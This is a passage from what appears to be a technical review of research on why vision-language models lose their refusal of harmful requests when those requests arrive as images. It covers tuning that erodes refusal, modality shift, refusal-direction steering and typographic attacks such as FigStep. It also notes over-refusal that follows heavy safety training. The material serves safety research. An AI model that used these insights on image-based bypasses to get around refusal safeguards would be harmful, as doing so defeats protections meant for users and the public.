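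Hidden states don't reliably show which weights changed, although the paper presents this as an analysis of weights. Each layer works on the output of earlier layers, so a difference in hidden states at layer 10 may come from weights that changed at layer 3.

In a second, more informative experiment, Lee and colleagues repeated the training with the weights in some layers frozen. This experiment had its own baseline, a text ASR of 58.6% with no layers frozen.

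| Frozen layers | ASR on text | ASR on images | Score on visual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0–5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| 6–14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15–31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

Only freezing layers 6 to 14 helped. It prevented roughly a third of the loss of refusal on text without hurting performance on visual tasks. Freezing the 17 upper layers changed far fewer weights but made the model no safer, so the benefit depends on which layers are frozen, not just how many.

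The same intervention lowered the ASR on images by only about six points. Lee and colleagues infer that the original model's safety knowledge is mostly about text. That is plausible, but freezing preserved only part of the model's refusal of harmful text, so the experiment can't show how often the model would refuse harmful images if all of that refusal had survived.

### Why one study found almost no erosion

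Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that three VLMs defended against toxic text nearly as often as their backbones did. They concluded that the training had preserved text refusal but failed to extend it to images. Their study differs from the others in several ways.

Differences in which weights were trained explain the disagreement better than the choice of backbone does. Vicuna 7B lost much of its refusal in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but InstructBLIP, which also uses Vicuna, showed little loss in Xu and colleagues' tests. InstructBLIP's developers trained the network that connects the vision encoder to the language model and left the language model frozen, so the training could not have weakened its refusal of text requests.

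That can be only part of the answer, because the other two VLMs had retrained backbones. For them, the type of prompt probably matters. Xu and colleagues asked the models to describe toxic captions, such as captions of violent or pornographic pictures, whereas the other studies asked for help with harmful acts. Even two sets of direct requests can give quite different results for the same model. Zong and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 3 points on plain harmful instructions and 17 on XSTest's unsafe questions.

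Two of the studies compared Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat and got different results. Xu and colleagues found its defence against harmful text prompts almost unchanged, while Pantazopoulos and colleagues found that it gave harmful answers more often. The second study attached an image to every harmful question.

Xu and colleagues also used a different metric, with LLaMA-2-7B judging whether each response was toxic. A model could pass this test without refusing if it described a toxic caption in neutral language, so the defence rate could stay stable even if the model refused less often. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, but frozen weights and different prompts could account for much of the disagreement.

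### Repairing text and images separately

Lee and colleagues also tried to restore safety with further training. They trained some models on VLGuard, Zong and colleagues' set of about 3,000 image-based instructions and responses, both harmful and harmless. For others, they started from Tulu-2 7B, a language model with the same architecture as LLaMA-2, and trained on pairs of better and worse responses.

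| Model and safety training | ASR on text | ASR on images | Refusal of harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 VLM, none | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| LLaMA-2 VLM, VLGuard mixed into visual instruction tuning | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| LLaMA-2 VLM, VLGuard afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |
| Tulu-2 VLM, none | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
| Tulu-2 VLM, text-only preferences | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
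| Tulu-2 VLM, image-and-text preferences | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

A model's safety on text and on images can improve almost independently. Training on text-only preferences lowered Tulu-2's ASR by 24 points on text but by less than five on images, which is good evidence for the second explanation. Mixing VLGuard into the tuning lowered ASR by 93 points on images but by only 10 on text. A model can become much safer on image benchmarks while remaining easy to attack with text.

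The mixed model's result on images calls for some caution. Its ASR was zero on *FigStep* but 39.5% on SIUO, a benchmark where a harmless image and a harmless text combine into something unsafe. *FigStep* puts its requests in a recognisable visual format, and the model could have learned to refuse that format. The over-refusal test would not detect this because it contains only text, but a test with harmless typographic requests would.

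Training on VLGuard afterwards nearly eliminated unsafe answers, but the model then refused 73.2% of harmless XSTest questions. Its average on three visual benchmarks also fell, from 64.3% to 42.3%. Lee and colleagues suggest that it forgot some of its visual training. But most of the drop came from one benchmark, MME, which fell from 61.2% to 2.0%, while the other two fell by only three to five points. MME's questions have two possible answers, so random guessing should score about 50%. A score of 2% suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in the expected form, perhaps because it was refusing.

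The remedy that Lee and colleagues recommend is to average the weights of two models. One is the model trained on VLGuard afterwards, with weights θ_safe, and the other is a VLM with extra training on multimodal chat, with weights θ_chat:

θ_merged = 0.4 θ_safe + 0.6 θ_chat

The merged model had an ASR of 0.3% on text and 0.7% on images, and scored 61.6% on the visual benchmarks. The researchers chose the value 0.4 by comparing results on the same safety and visual benchmarks, so these figures may somewhat overstate how well merging works. With Vicuna as the backbone, merging reduced refusals of harmless text from 92.8% to 31.1%, but the visual score was 49.4%, compared with 61.1% for the VLM without safety training.

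### The modality shift and the projector

If refusal fails to extend to images, the cause may be the projector rather than the later tuning of the backbone. To examine this, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, measured the modality shift, which they call the modality gap, by comparing the means and covariances of visual and text tokens at every layer. They then tested how often each VLM answered unsafely when given 750 harmful written requests from the HADES benchmark, each paired with a related image.

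VLMs with a larger shift gave more unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.71 for the shift in the finished models and 0.78 for the shift after projector training, before visual instruction tuning. The two measurements of the shift had a correlation of 0.93. Yang and colleagues conclude that the shift arises during projector training and persists afterwards.

If so, part of the safety problem begins at a stage when the backbone is frozen, so its refusal mechanism cannot weaken. But the correlations support this only weakly, because they come from about five models. With five independent data points, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. These points aren't independent, since the ordinary and LoRA versions of LLaVA share a projector. The models also differ in size and training data, which could affect safety directly.

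Later tuning can also change the shift. By Yang and colleagues' measure, it started at 3.35 in both LLaVA-1.5-7B and its LoRA version. After tuning, it fell to 3.09 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and rose to 3.81 in the LoRA version.

Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce the shift directly. They added a penalty to the projector's training, equal to the average squared distance between visual tokens and the text tokens of the caption. For a single visual token v and text tokens t₁ to tₙ with average t̄, the penalty works out as:

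(1/n) Σ ‖v − tᵢ‖² = ‖v − t̄‖² + (1/n) Σ ‖tᵢ − t̄‖²

The last term does not depend on the image, so the penalty pulls every visual token towards the caption's average text vector rather than towards the word that matches its part of the picture.

The method lowered the average unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B (LoRA) from 50.4% to 44.8%. Its backbone, Vicuna, had a rate of 12.4% on text alone, so the method closed about 15% of the gap between them. The largest improvement, from 68.3% to 52.0%, was on harmful written requests paired with real photographs. On *FigStep*, where the image contains the request, the rate barely changed (59.0% to 58.8%). Reducing the shift seems to have made images interfere less with the refusal of written requests, without making the model more likely to refuse requests inside images.

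ShareGPT4V, a VLM with the same architecture but different training data, fits that pattern less well. Its average unsafe rate fell from 39.5% to 30.6%, and its *FigStep* rate fell from 46.9% to 35.1%.

The intervention is better evidence of cause than the correlations because it changes one part of the training and the resulting model is safer. But it doesn't establish that the smaller shift makes the model safer. Pulling all visual tokens towards an average may also remove information from them, and LLaVA's score on a test of reading text in images fell slightly, from 58.2% to 55.6%. The model might be safer because an image that conveys less interferes less with the written request. Applying the penalty at other layers or during the later tuning gave smaller gains on the photographs. At other layers, it also raised the unsafe rate on HADES's generated images.

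*FigStep* also shows why erosion alone is unlikely to explain failures on images. Vicuna answered 0.5% of these requests unsafely when they were given as text, while the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 59.0% unsafely when they were given as images. In Zong and colleagues' tests of the same two models, visual instruction tuning raised the ASR on text by 7 points for plain instructions and by about 22 points for XSTest's unsafe questions. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but the increase on text would have to be several times larger to explain the failures on images.

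Absolute rates from these studies are not comparable. Yang and colleagues report unsafe rates of 30% to 36% on *MM-SafetyBench*, with Beaver-dam-7B as the judge. Lee and colleagues, using Llama Guard 3, report an average attack success rate of 97.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B across a group of benchmarks that includes *MM-SafetyBench*.

### Natively multimodal models

Many newer models have no separate stage in which a finished chat model learns to read images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards training on images from the start, and cites Llama 4, Gemini and K2.5 as examples. Such models have no original text-only version to compare with the VLM, so Lee and colleagues' method of measuring erosion doesn't apply.

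Li and colleagues found that natively multimodal models can also refuse less often when the harm is in an image. They did not test the original backbones of their six adapted models, so they could not determine whether any of the ten models had become less likely to refuse harmful text requests.

The line between adapted and natively multimodal models is also uncertain. Li and colleagues class Qwen3-VL as adapted and Qwen3.5 as natively multimodal, but *FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which sorts VLMs by how deeply visual information enters the language model, puts both in the same group. Zhang and colleagues also warn that depth of fusion varies with model family, size and training data, so differences between their groups are only correlations.

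Refusal could still weaken in a natively multimodal model, but at a different point in training. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning updates the whole backbone in models that combine text and images from the first layer. When developers use separate runs to improve mathematics, coding and safety, improving one can worsen another. A fair test would compare refusal of the same written requests before and after each run, but developers seldom release the intermediate versions of the model that this requires.

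Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* that models still respond safely much less often when an image makes a harmless question harmful than when the text is explicitly unsafe.

Refusal rates can also differ between types of requests that include images. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of posing unsafe requests about images. Before safety training, the refusal rate on one benchmark was 78.0% for requests phrased as questions and 9.7% for requests to locate something in the picture. Since both types include an image, the change from text to images alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Refusal may not have generalized to an unfamiliar task.

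## Does the text refusal direction respond to harmful images?

Images move a VLM's hidden states along the refusal direction found in text. But harmless images can move them almost as far as harmful ones, and even then the model may still answer the request. The claim that the direction "fires" for harmful images could therefore mean that these images increase the projection onto that direction, that they increase it more than harmless images do, or that the model refuses.

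### What a high projection means

Studies build the direction from different sets of inputs, which changes what a high projection means. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless text prompts, so a high projection on their direction means that an input resembles the harmful prompts. Because their models refused nearly all of the harmful prompts, the resemblance could reflect either harm or refusal.

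D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, started with 100 harmful and 100 harmless text prompts, kept only the harmful ones that the model refused and the harmless ones that it accepted, and averaged the hidden states at the last input token. A high projection onto the resulting direction means that an input resembles refused harmful text. This filtering stops harmful prompts that the model answers from diluting the average, but it also makes harm and refusal coincide completely in the remaining prompts. It can also leave few examples, as with LLaVA-1.5, which refused only 33 of the 100 harmful prompts.

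Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, used only harmful text prompts, the 520 in AdvBench. They subtracted the average for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts it refused. A high projection means that an input resembles the harmful requests the model refuses more than those it answers. This comes closer to isolating the decision to refuse. But the refused prompts may also be more blatant, and if a model refuses nearly all of AdvBench, there are few answered prompts to average.

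*V-DEAL*, a study of video models, computes its refusal direction as the average over refusals minus the average over all other responses, on XSTest and *MM-SafetyBench*. Since *MM-SafetyBench* contains images, this isn't purely a text direction. A high projection means that an input resembles a mixture of refused written requests and refused requests with images.

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of 20 chosen tokens instead of subtracting averages. A language model converts its final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and *HiddenDetect* applies the same conversion to the hidden state at every layer. It then computes the cosine similarity between those scores and a vector with ones at the 20 tokens and zeros elsewhere. The tokens include "sorry" and "unfortunately", but also "illegal", "deadly" and "criminal". A high similarity therefore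 means that the hidden state gives high scores to words of apology or words about danger, so a model preparing an accurate description of a crime scene could also produce one.

Values from these methods can't be compared with each other, and even a single direction may not represent the same thing on new inputs. *Compositional Unalignment* cites evidence that steering vectors generalise unreliably, and images differ greatly from the text prompts that most of these directions come from.

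### Harmless images also point towards refusal

D'Incà and colleagues tested their text direction on ViSU, a collection that pairs harmful images with harmless ones. They asked Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B to caption the images while amplifying whatever component along the unit direction u the hidden state already had:

h′ = h + α (u · h) u

If the direction separated harmful from harmless images well, this steering would make the models refuse only the harmful ones. With α = 1, the models did refuse harmful images more often in the vast majority of layers, so the text direction carries some information about harm in images. The result also suggests that the direction can still trigger refusal when an image is present. But the models often refused harmless images too. Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of them when steered at layer 10.

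To find out why, they examined the hidden states at one layer of Gemma 3. The hidden states for harmful and harmless images both projected strongly onto the refusal direction. They infer that the presence of an image adds a large component to the last input token's hidden state, and that this component points partly along the refusal direction whatever the image shows.

They measured the problem with a separation score. It uses cosine similarity, which is the projection onto u divided by the length of the hidden state:

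Sep = (mean cosine with u, harmful images) − (mean cosine with u, harmless images)

A high score means that harmful images align with the refusal direction more than harmless ones do, and a score of zero means that both align with it equally on average. The score was close to zero in Gemma 3 and only slightly higher in the other two models.

The researchers then estimated the component that all images share. They gave each model plain images in random colours, averaged the resulting hidden states to get μ, and subtracted that average from the hidden state of every real image:

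h_c = h − μ

This step, called centring, uses no harmful images. It raised the separation score across layers in all three models. In Gemma 3, harmful images moved towards the text prompts that the model had refused, and harmless images towards those it had accepted.

An invented example shows what centring does and doesn't change. Suppose each hidden state has two components, one along u and one perpendicular to it. The hidden states for the plain coloured images average (50, 120). Those for two harmful images are (53, 124) and (54, 123), and those for two harmless images are (47, 124) and (46, 123).

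| Invented image | Projection before centring | Cosine before | Projection after centring | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 53 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Harmful B | 54 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Harmless C | 47 | 0.35 | −3 | −0.60 |
| Harmless D | 46 | 0.35 | −4 | −0.80 |

Before centring, all four images project strongly onto the text refusal direction, and the separation score is 0.045. Centring raises the score to 1.4, but the gap between the average projections of harmful and harmless images stays at 7. The score rises because centring makes the hidden states much shorter, so the same gap is a far larger share of their length.

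Centring therefore raises the separation score without adding information about harm. That information was already in the hidden states, but it was small compared with a component common to all images. This component may also make harm harder for the model's later layers to detect, because they rescale hidden states before using them and so may respond more to the gap's size relative to the whole hidden state than to its absolute size.

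The finding supports the modality shift hypothesis over the missing mechanism hypothesis, because a fixed correction computed from blank images was enough to reveal the difference between harmful and harmless images. But the shift places images too far towards refusal, whereas the simplest version of the modality shift hypothesis predicts that they fall short of the level at which the model refuses. Despite this shift, the models still caption nearly all the harmless images.

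This shift might help explain the finding in *The Uncontrolled Variable* that a blank image makes some models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, refuse more harmless but toxic-looking prompts. If the presence of an image moves the hidden state towards refusal, the model would start refusing these borderline prompts first. But nobody has tested this link directly, and plain harmless images with a request for a caption show no such effect.

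MARS, a steering method that D'Incà and colleagues built on the centred projection, provides further evidence. Without centring, the refusal rate on harmless images rose from 10.3% to 63.9% in InternVL 3.5 and from 7.3% to 99.2% in another VLM, Molmo2. In Gemma 3, it rose only from 1.3% to 4.0%, although Gemma 3 had shown the strongest misalignment. The effect evidently depends on more than the separation score, perhaps also on the layer. Eight coloured images worked about as well as 128, which suggests the component common to all images is easy to estimate.

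The test's main weakness is that it asks for captions. In ViSU, the image may be harmful but the user's request usually isn't, so a low separation score doesn't necessarily indicate a fault. Without steering, Qwen3-VL 8B refused 14.2% of the harmful images, whereas it refused most depicted requests in the experiment by Li and colleagues. A better test would pair harmful and harmless depicted requests with the same instruction to list the steps, then compare their projections onto the refusal direction.

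### Refused and answered requests overlap

Guo and colleagues asked whether the direction separates harmful requests that a model refuses from those it answers. They studied three models that accept text, images and audio: Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B. They used 472 requests for this analysis from their main dataset, Omni-SafetyBench, which presents each harmful request in many formats.

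First, Guo and colleagues estimated a separate refusal direction for each format (text, images and audio) by subtracting the average hidden state on answered requests from the average on refused ones. The directions were highly similar across formats in the later layers, and most similar at the final layer. They conclude that the three formats largely share one refusal direction. They point out that random vectors in such high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular, so separate mechanisms would not necessarily have produced similar directions.

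However, random vectors are a weak baseline for the final layer, because the hidden state there determines the first token of the answer. Requests that lead to "I'm sorry" should differ from answered requests in much the same way whether they arrived as text or as images. Similarity at that layer shows that a model expresses refusal similarly for both formats, but not whether it detects harm similarly. The similarity across the last 12 to 16 layers is better evidence of shared harm detection, but those layers also come late in the computation.

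They then measured the modality shift, which they call drift. For each request, they subtracted the hidden state of the text version from that of the multimodal version, and averaged the differences to get a vector g_raw. Finally, they removed the part of g_raw that lies along the refusal direction r:

g = g_raw − (g_raw · r / ‖r‖²) r

This definition discards the part of the shift along the refusal direction r, which an earlier correction called ShiftDC targets, and keeps only the part perpendicular to r. D'Incà and colleagues found that images push hidden states along r. The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the same shift.

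Conditional refusal separability (CRS) measures how well the projection onto r separates refused from answered requests among inputs with a similar amount of drift. For each harmful input in a chosen range of drift, let a be its average distance along r from the other inputs in its own group, refused or answered. Let b be its average distance from the inputs in the opposite group. The input's score is:

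s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

CRS is the average of s over all inputs in the range. It runs from −1 to 1, and lower values mean more overlap. In an invented example, refused requests with projections of 4 and 5 and answered requests with projections of 0 and 1 give a CRS of 0.75. If the refused requests have projections of 2 and 4 and the answered ones 1 and 3, the CRS is −0.25.

In all three models, CRS fell and the attack success rate (ASR) rose as drift increased. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, the model that the researchers plotted, image-only inputs had the largest drift. On separate test requests, ASR across the three models was 82% to 86% when the request came as an image, compared with 13% to 43% when it combined text, sound and images. The judge first excluded responses in which the model hadn't understood the request, so misreading alone can't account for the high ASR on images.

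A constant shift within one layer cannot by itself produce this result, because it doesn't change the distances between projections and so doesn't change CRS. Refused and answered requests overlap more only if their averages move closer together or the projections within each group spread out. This looks more like a weakened signal than the constant shift that D'Incà and colleagues removed by centring. A shift in early layers could still contribute to the weakening, because it can change how later, nonlinear layers process the request.

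Each format occupies its own range of drift, so sorting inputs by drift also partly sorts them by format. The decline in CRS could therefore reflect some other difference between formats, such as images and speech. However, subtracting g lowered ASR and partly restored CRS, and the researchers based their remedy, ReGap, on this step. So drift probably contributes to the failures, but the intervention doesn't show how much of the decline in CRS drift explains.

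The choice of layer also affects how to interpret CRS. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the researchers computed it at layer 35 of 36, where the hidden state should largely reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Overlap at that layer means the text direction has become a poorer indicator of the model's decision, but we can't tell from it whether the model detected the harm in earlier layers.

Using a single drift direction is also a simplification. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that images, audio and video may each shift hidden states differently. If so, an average over all formats only roughly describes the shift that images cause.

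### Refusal signals in requests that the model answers

A direction can separate harmful from harmless inputs even if the model doesn't act on the difference. Jiang and colleagues used their refusal-word score to detect harmful inputs in three older VLMs before the models generated any output. They picked the layers where the score best separated six harmful examples from six harmless ones, then combined those layers' scores into one number for each new input.

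The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scoring would give 0.5.

| Model | *FigStep* requests as text | *FigStep* requests as images | *MM-SafetyBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.997 |
| CogVLM | 0.962 | 0.823 | 0.991 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.910 |

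These figures include harmful requests that the models answered. LLaVA's AUROC of 0.997 can't come only from the requests it refused. Suppose the model answered a share a of the harmful requests, and each of those outscored a harmless input half the time, as expected by chance. Even if every refused request outscored every harmless input, the AUROC would be 1 − a/2. An AUROC of 0.997 would therefore require the model to have answered at most 0.6% of the harmful requests.

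LLaVA-1.6 almost certainly answered more than that, since similar models gave unsafe answers to about a third of the requests in *MM-SafetyBench* in Yang and colleagues' tests. So the score must also have been high for many requests that the model answered. The conclusion is less certain for *FigStep* images because, by the same calculation, up to 31% of those requests could carry no signal.

But the signal may partly reflect the style of the request. The harmful inputs mostly ask for detailed steps, while the harmless inputs paired with the image benchmarks come from MM-Vet, a general test of visual ability with questions such as which fruit is next to the plums. A detector could therefore do well by recognising requests for detailed steps. Three of the six harmful examples that Jiang and colleagues used to choose layers also follow the templates of the two image benchmarks.

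On XSTest, where harmless questions are written to sound like harmful ones, LLaVA's AUROC was 0.868 and Qwen-VL-Chat's was 0.762. XSTest contains only text, so these figures don't measure how well the models separate such requests in images. But they suggest that the results on *MM-SafetyBench* were near-perfect partly because its harmful requests were compared with harmless ones that were easy to tell apart. An image test would be more convincing if its harmless requests had the same format as the harmful ones, such as a list of steps for baking a cake.

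In all three models, the AUROC was 0.10 to 0.14 lower for *FigStep* as images than as text, although the harmless inputs differ between the two columns. This fits a refusal signal that is still present but weaker when the requests are images.

The signal also did not last through the network. In LLaVA-1.6, harmful *FigStep* images separated best from harmless images around layer 23, but in the final layer many of them scored below harmless ones. When Jiang and colleagues excluded the layers they had selected, the AUROC for *FigStep* images fell to 0.502, no better than chance. A strong refusal signal in the middle layers evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse.

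### Does the direction fire?

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that in late layers of Qwen3-VL-32B, harmful text activated the refusal direction most and harmful images activated it moderately. *V-DEAL* allows a similar comparison for harmful videos paired with harmless questions about them. The table gives the average projection onto the refusal direction in six models. Each model has its own scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

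| Model | Harmless text | Harmful text | Harmful video, harmless question | ASR for harmful video, harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −0.06 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.11 | 0.01 | −0.13 | 42.7% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −8.13 | 41.97 | 10.79 | 47.8% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 4.16 | 23.94 | 9.72 | 55.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −19.29 | 3.69 | −0.16 | 49.1% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 18.17 | 30.88 | 20.70 | 36.1% |

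In every model, harmful video produced a lower projection than harmful text. In four of them, harmful video still produced a higher projection than harmless text, as we would expect if the signal were weak. In the two Qwen models, it produced a lower projection than harmless text.

However, the comparison has no harmless video. D'Incà and colleagues found that harmless images can also project strongly onto the refusal direction, so the increase in four models might come from the presence of any video. In the Qwen models, a general shift away from refusal could hide a response to harm. These averages therefore can't establish whether the direction distinguishes harmful videos from harmless ones.

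The projection onto the refusal direction also poorly predicts how often different models answer unsafely. In InternVL3.5, harmful video raised the projection 83% of the way from the harmless-text average to the harmful-text average, yet the model answered unsafely 49.1% of the time. In InternVideo2.5, harmful video raised it only 20% of the way, but the model answered unsafely less often, 36.1% of the time. The direction may track refusal better in some models than in others.

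Changing the question can affect refusal more than the projection would suggest. On average, the six models refused 53.05% of harmful questions about harmful videos, compared with 14.22% of harmless questions about them. But in Qwen2.5-VL, the average projection was nearly the same for both kinds of question, at −0.12 and −0.13. Either a small difference along the direction has a large effect on refusal in this model, or its refusals depend partly on something the direction doesn't capture.

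The ViSU images show more clearly that an image can activate the text refusal direction without causing a refusal. Harmless images projected strongly onto this direction, but without steering, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5 refused at most 0.5% of them, compared with 11.2% to 18.2% of the harmful images. What the images show therefore affects the models' behaviour, even where projections onto the uncentred direction barely differ between harmful and harmless images.

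The text refusal direction activates for images in most of the models tested, but its activation alone is a poor guide to whether an image is harmful. Centring shows that the hidden states contain some information about harm. The overlap that Guo and colleagues found suggests that this information may be too weak or too inconsistent to produce reliable refusals. Neither they nor D'Incà and colleagues removed the text direction to see whether models would stop refusing images, so the refusals that images do trigger could depend partly on another mechanism.

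## At which layers does the refusal mechanism miss the image?

Images move hidden states along the text refusal direction, but often without causing a refusal. One possible reason is that the visual tokens don't hold the harmful content in a form the backbone can use. Another is that they do, but the content reaches the position that produces the first word of the answer too late or not at all. Xu and colleagues made a detailed attempt to find the layers responsible. Their experiments are decent evidence about where harmful text triggers refusal, but weaker evidence about why harmful images often don't trigger it.

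### The same content as a caption and as an image

Xu and colleagues collected 20,531 images from existing datasets. Just over half showed alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives or insulting gestures, and the rest showed gore or pornography. They captioned each image with LLaVA-NeXT, which is from the same family as one of the models they tested. They then gave each VLM either the image or its caption and told it to describe the harmful content. The table shows how often the models avoided a toxic response for four of the seven topics.

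| Subject | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, text | Image | InstructBLIP, text | Image | Qwen-VL-Chat, text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 51.94% | 1.95% | 39.27% | 0.75% | 86.90% | 5.72% |
| Knives | 43.06% | 1.22% | 30.60% | 0.23% | 88.73% | 5.40% |
| Alcohol | 32.03% | 0.25% | 21.05% | 0.00% | 83.25% | 5.48% |
| Gore | 11.72% | 0.56% | 7.11% | 0.12% | 33.86% | 1.46% |

All three models lost nearly all of their defence when the content arrived as an image. In one published example, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral described a revolver and the bullets around it and estimated their calibre, so poor image recognition doesn't explain the loss. Stronger safety training on text didn't help much. When Xu and colleagues built a VLM on a language model trained this way, it defended against only 3% to 11% of images, depending on the subject.

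These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their rates are now mainly of historical interest. The rates probably also reflect the task, since describing a revolver on a table is usually reasonable. Newer models often refuse requests depicted in images, but they also seldom refused when D'Incà and colleagues asked them to caption harmful images.

### Where an apology first appears

To find where refusal of text begins, Xu and colleagues turned the last position's hidden state at every layer into word probabilities, with the conversion that Jiang and colleagues used for their refusal-word score. For each word x and layer j, they computed how sharply the word's probability had risen since the previous layer:

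D_j(x) = log [P_j(x) / P_{j−1}(x)]

They took refusal to start at the first layer where an apology word, such as "sorry", has the largest D. Because D depends on a ratio, that word can still be unlikely. For example, if "sorry" rose from 0.01% to 1% and "the" rose from 20% to 60%, "sorry" would have the larger D, because its probability increased a hundredfold and that of "the" only threefold.

The researchers added an instruction to reply "Sorry but I cannot" to toxic input, then applied this method to harmful captions that the models had refused. Some of the layers it finds could therefore be where the models follow that instruction, rather than where their own safety training takes effect.

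Attention from the last position to the harmful words peaked in the same layers. The researchers then blocked attention to those words in five layers at a time. The defence rate fell most when they blocked the layers that the apology method had found. But this test doesn't show whether the block stopped the model from detecting harm or from reading the words, since a model that can't read "gun" would have no reason to refuse. Asking the model to name the weapon under the same block would have helped to distinguish the two.

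Xu and colleagues averaged the hidden states of each image's tokens, did the same for its caption, and computed the cosine similarity between the two averages. In the layers where text triggered refusal, the similarity was well below the CLIP score for the same pairs. They conclude that the images' hidden states have shifted away from those of text with the same meaning, so these layers don't process them correctly.

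The comparison with CLIP is hard to interpret because cosine similarities from two different networks have no common scale. Low similarity within one network also doesn't prove that meaning is lost. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, compared photographs of apples and oranges with the words "apple" and "orange" in Gemma 3 4B. The similarities varied widely from layer to layer and sometimes fell below zero, even after the researchers subtracted estimates of what all words and all images have in common. Yet in the early and late layers, each word was reliably more similar to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other. A more informative test of the 20,531 pairs would check whether each image is closer to its own caption than to the captions of other images.

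### Adding the caption to the image

Xu and colleagues then tried to repair the images' hidden states directly. At a chosen layer, they added the average hidden state of the caption's tokens, t̄, to the hidden state h of every visual token:

h′ = h + t̄

This raised the defence rate on images, most of all in the layers where text triggered refusal. The paper presents the result as further evidence that poor alignment in those layers causes the failure, and builds on it to propose TGA, a training method that brings image states closer to caption states.

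The test shows that the later layers can produce a refusal from information stored at the image's positions, so neither those positions nor the presence of image content blocks the mechanism. However, t̄ contains the harmful caption, and such captions often triggered a defence on their own. Adding t̄ may therefore work much like pasting the caption into the prompt, with the image contributing nothing.

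The caption's average is t̄ = c + s, where c is common to all text and s is specific to this caption. If harmful images fail to trigger refusal because of a modality shift, adding c alone should make the model refuse them without making it refuse harmless images. If s causes the refusal, adding a caption about a gun to a picture of a kitten should also make the model refuse. Xu and colleagues report neither control. Their result is therefore consistent with an intact mechanism that images fail to trigger, but also with a backbone that forms no representation of harm from images at all.

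Another of their results hints that the harmful words matter. When they gave LLaVA-1.5 each image with a related caption from a large collection, the model's safety barely improved. Nearly all the captions in the collection were harmless, so many of the ones used probably left out what made the image harmful.

The added text could also work by attracting attention. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) picked eight words from each image's caption and replaced the visual tokens most similar to them in PaliGemma-3B with the vectors for those words. Those positions then received substantially more attention. Text-like vectors may therefore make a backbone attend to positions that would otherwise receive little attention.

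### How words in an image become language

The conversion from image to language is easier to trace with typographic requests, because it is clear which words the model should read. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer et al., 2026) studied this conversion in four VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B, by asking them to transcribe random English words printed over photographs.

Each layer's attention consists of many heads. The researchers converted each head's output at the last position into word probabilities and scored the head by the probability of the printed word. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in late layers. Replacing the outputs of the top 10% with their averages left the models unable to transcribe the words, while doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen late-layer heads impaired transcription less.

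The same heads also put objects into words. When Feucht and colleagues forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B produced the word "feathers". To find out what the heads could read from any visual token, the researchers combined their weights into one matrix:

L = Σ W_O W_V

W_V and W_O are the weights that determine what a head reads from a position and what it writes to the hidden state. Multiplying a visual token's hidden state by L approximates what all these heads would output if they attended to it. Starting at layer 0, where the image enters the backbone, the results decoded into fitting words. The content is therefore readable from the start, although the heads that normally read it are in much later layers.

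The researchers also tested whether the models use this content. They removed the "tractor" component from the image's hidden states and added a proportional amount of a "revolver" vector. Qwen3-VL-8B then described the photograph as a surreal image of a revolver modified to look like a classic car. So when newer VLMs miss harmful objects, they plausibly lose the information when later positions fetch it from the visual tokens, or afterwards. A lack of word-like content in the visual tokens seems an unlikely cause.

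The transcription task covers only part of how a model reads a request. Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed 93% of words printed over photographs but 5% of words on a white background. Typographic requests are usually whole sentences, often on plain backgrounds, so a model may use somewhat different heads to read them than it uses for the transcription task.

### Early or late alignment

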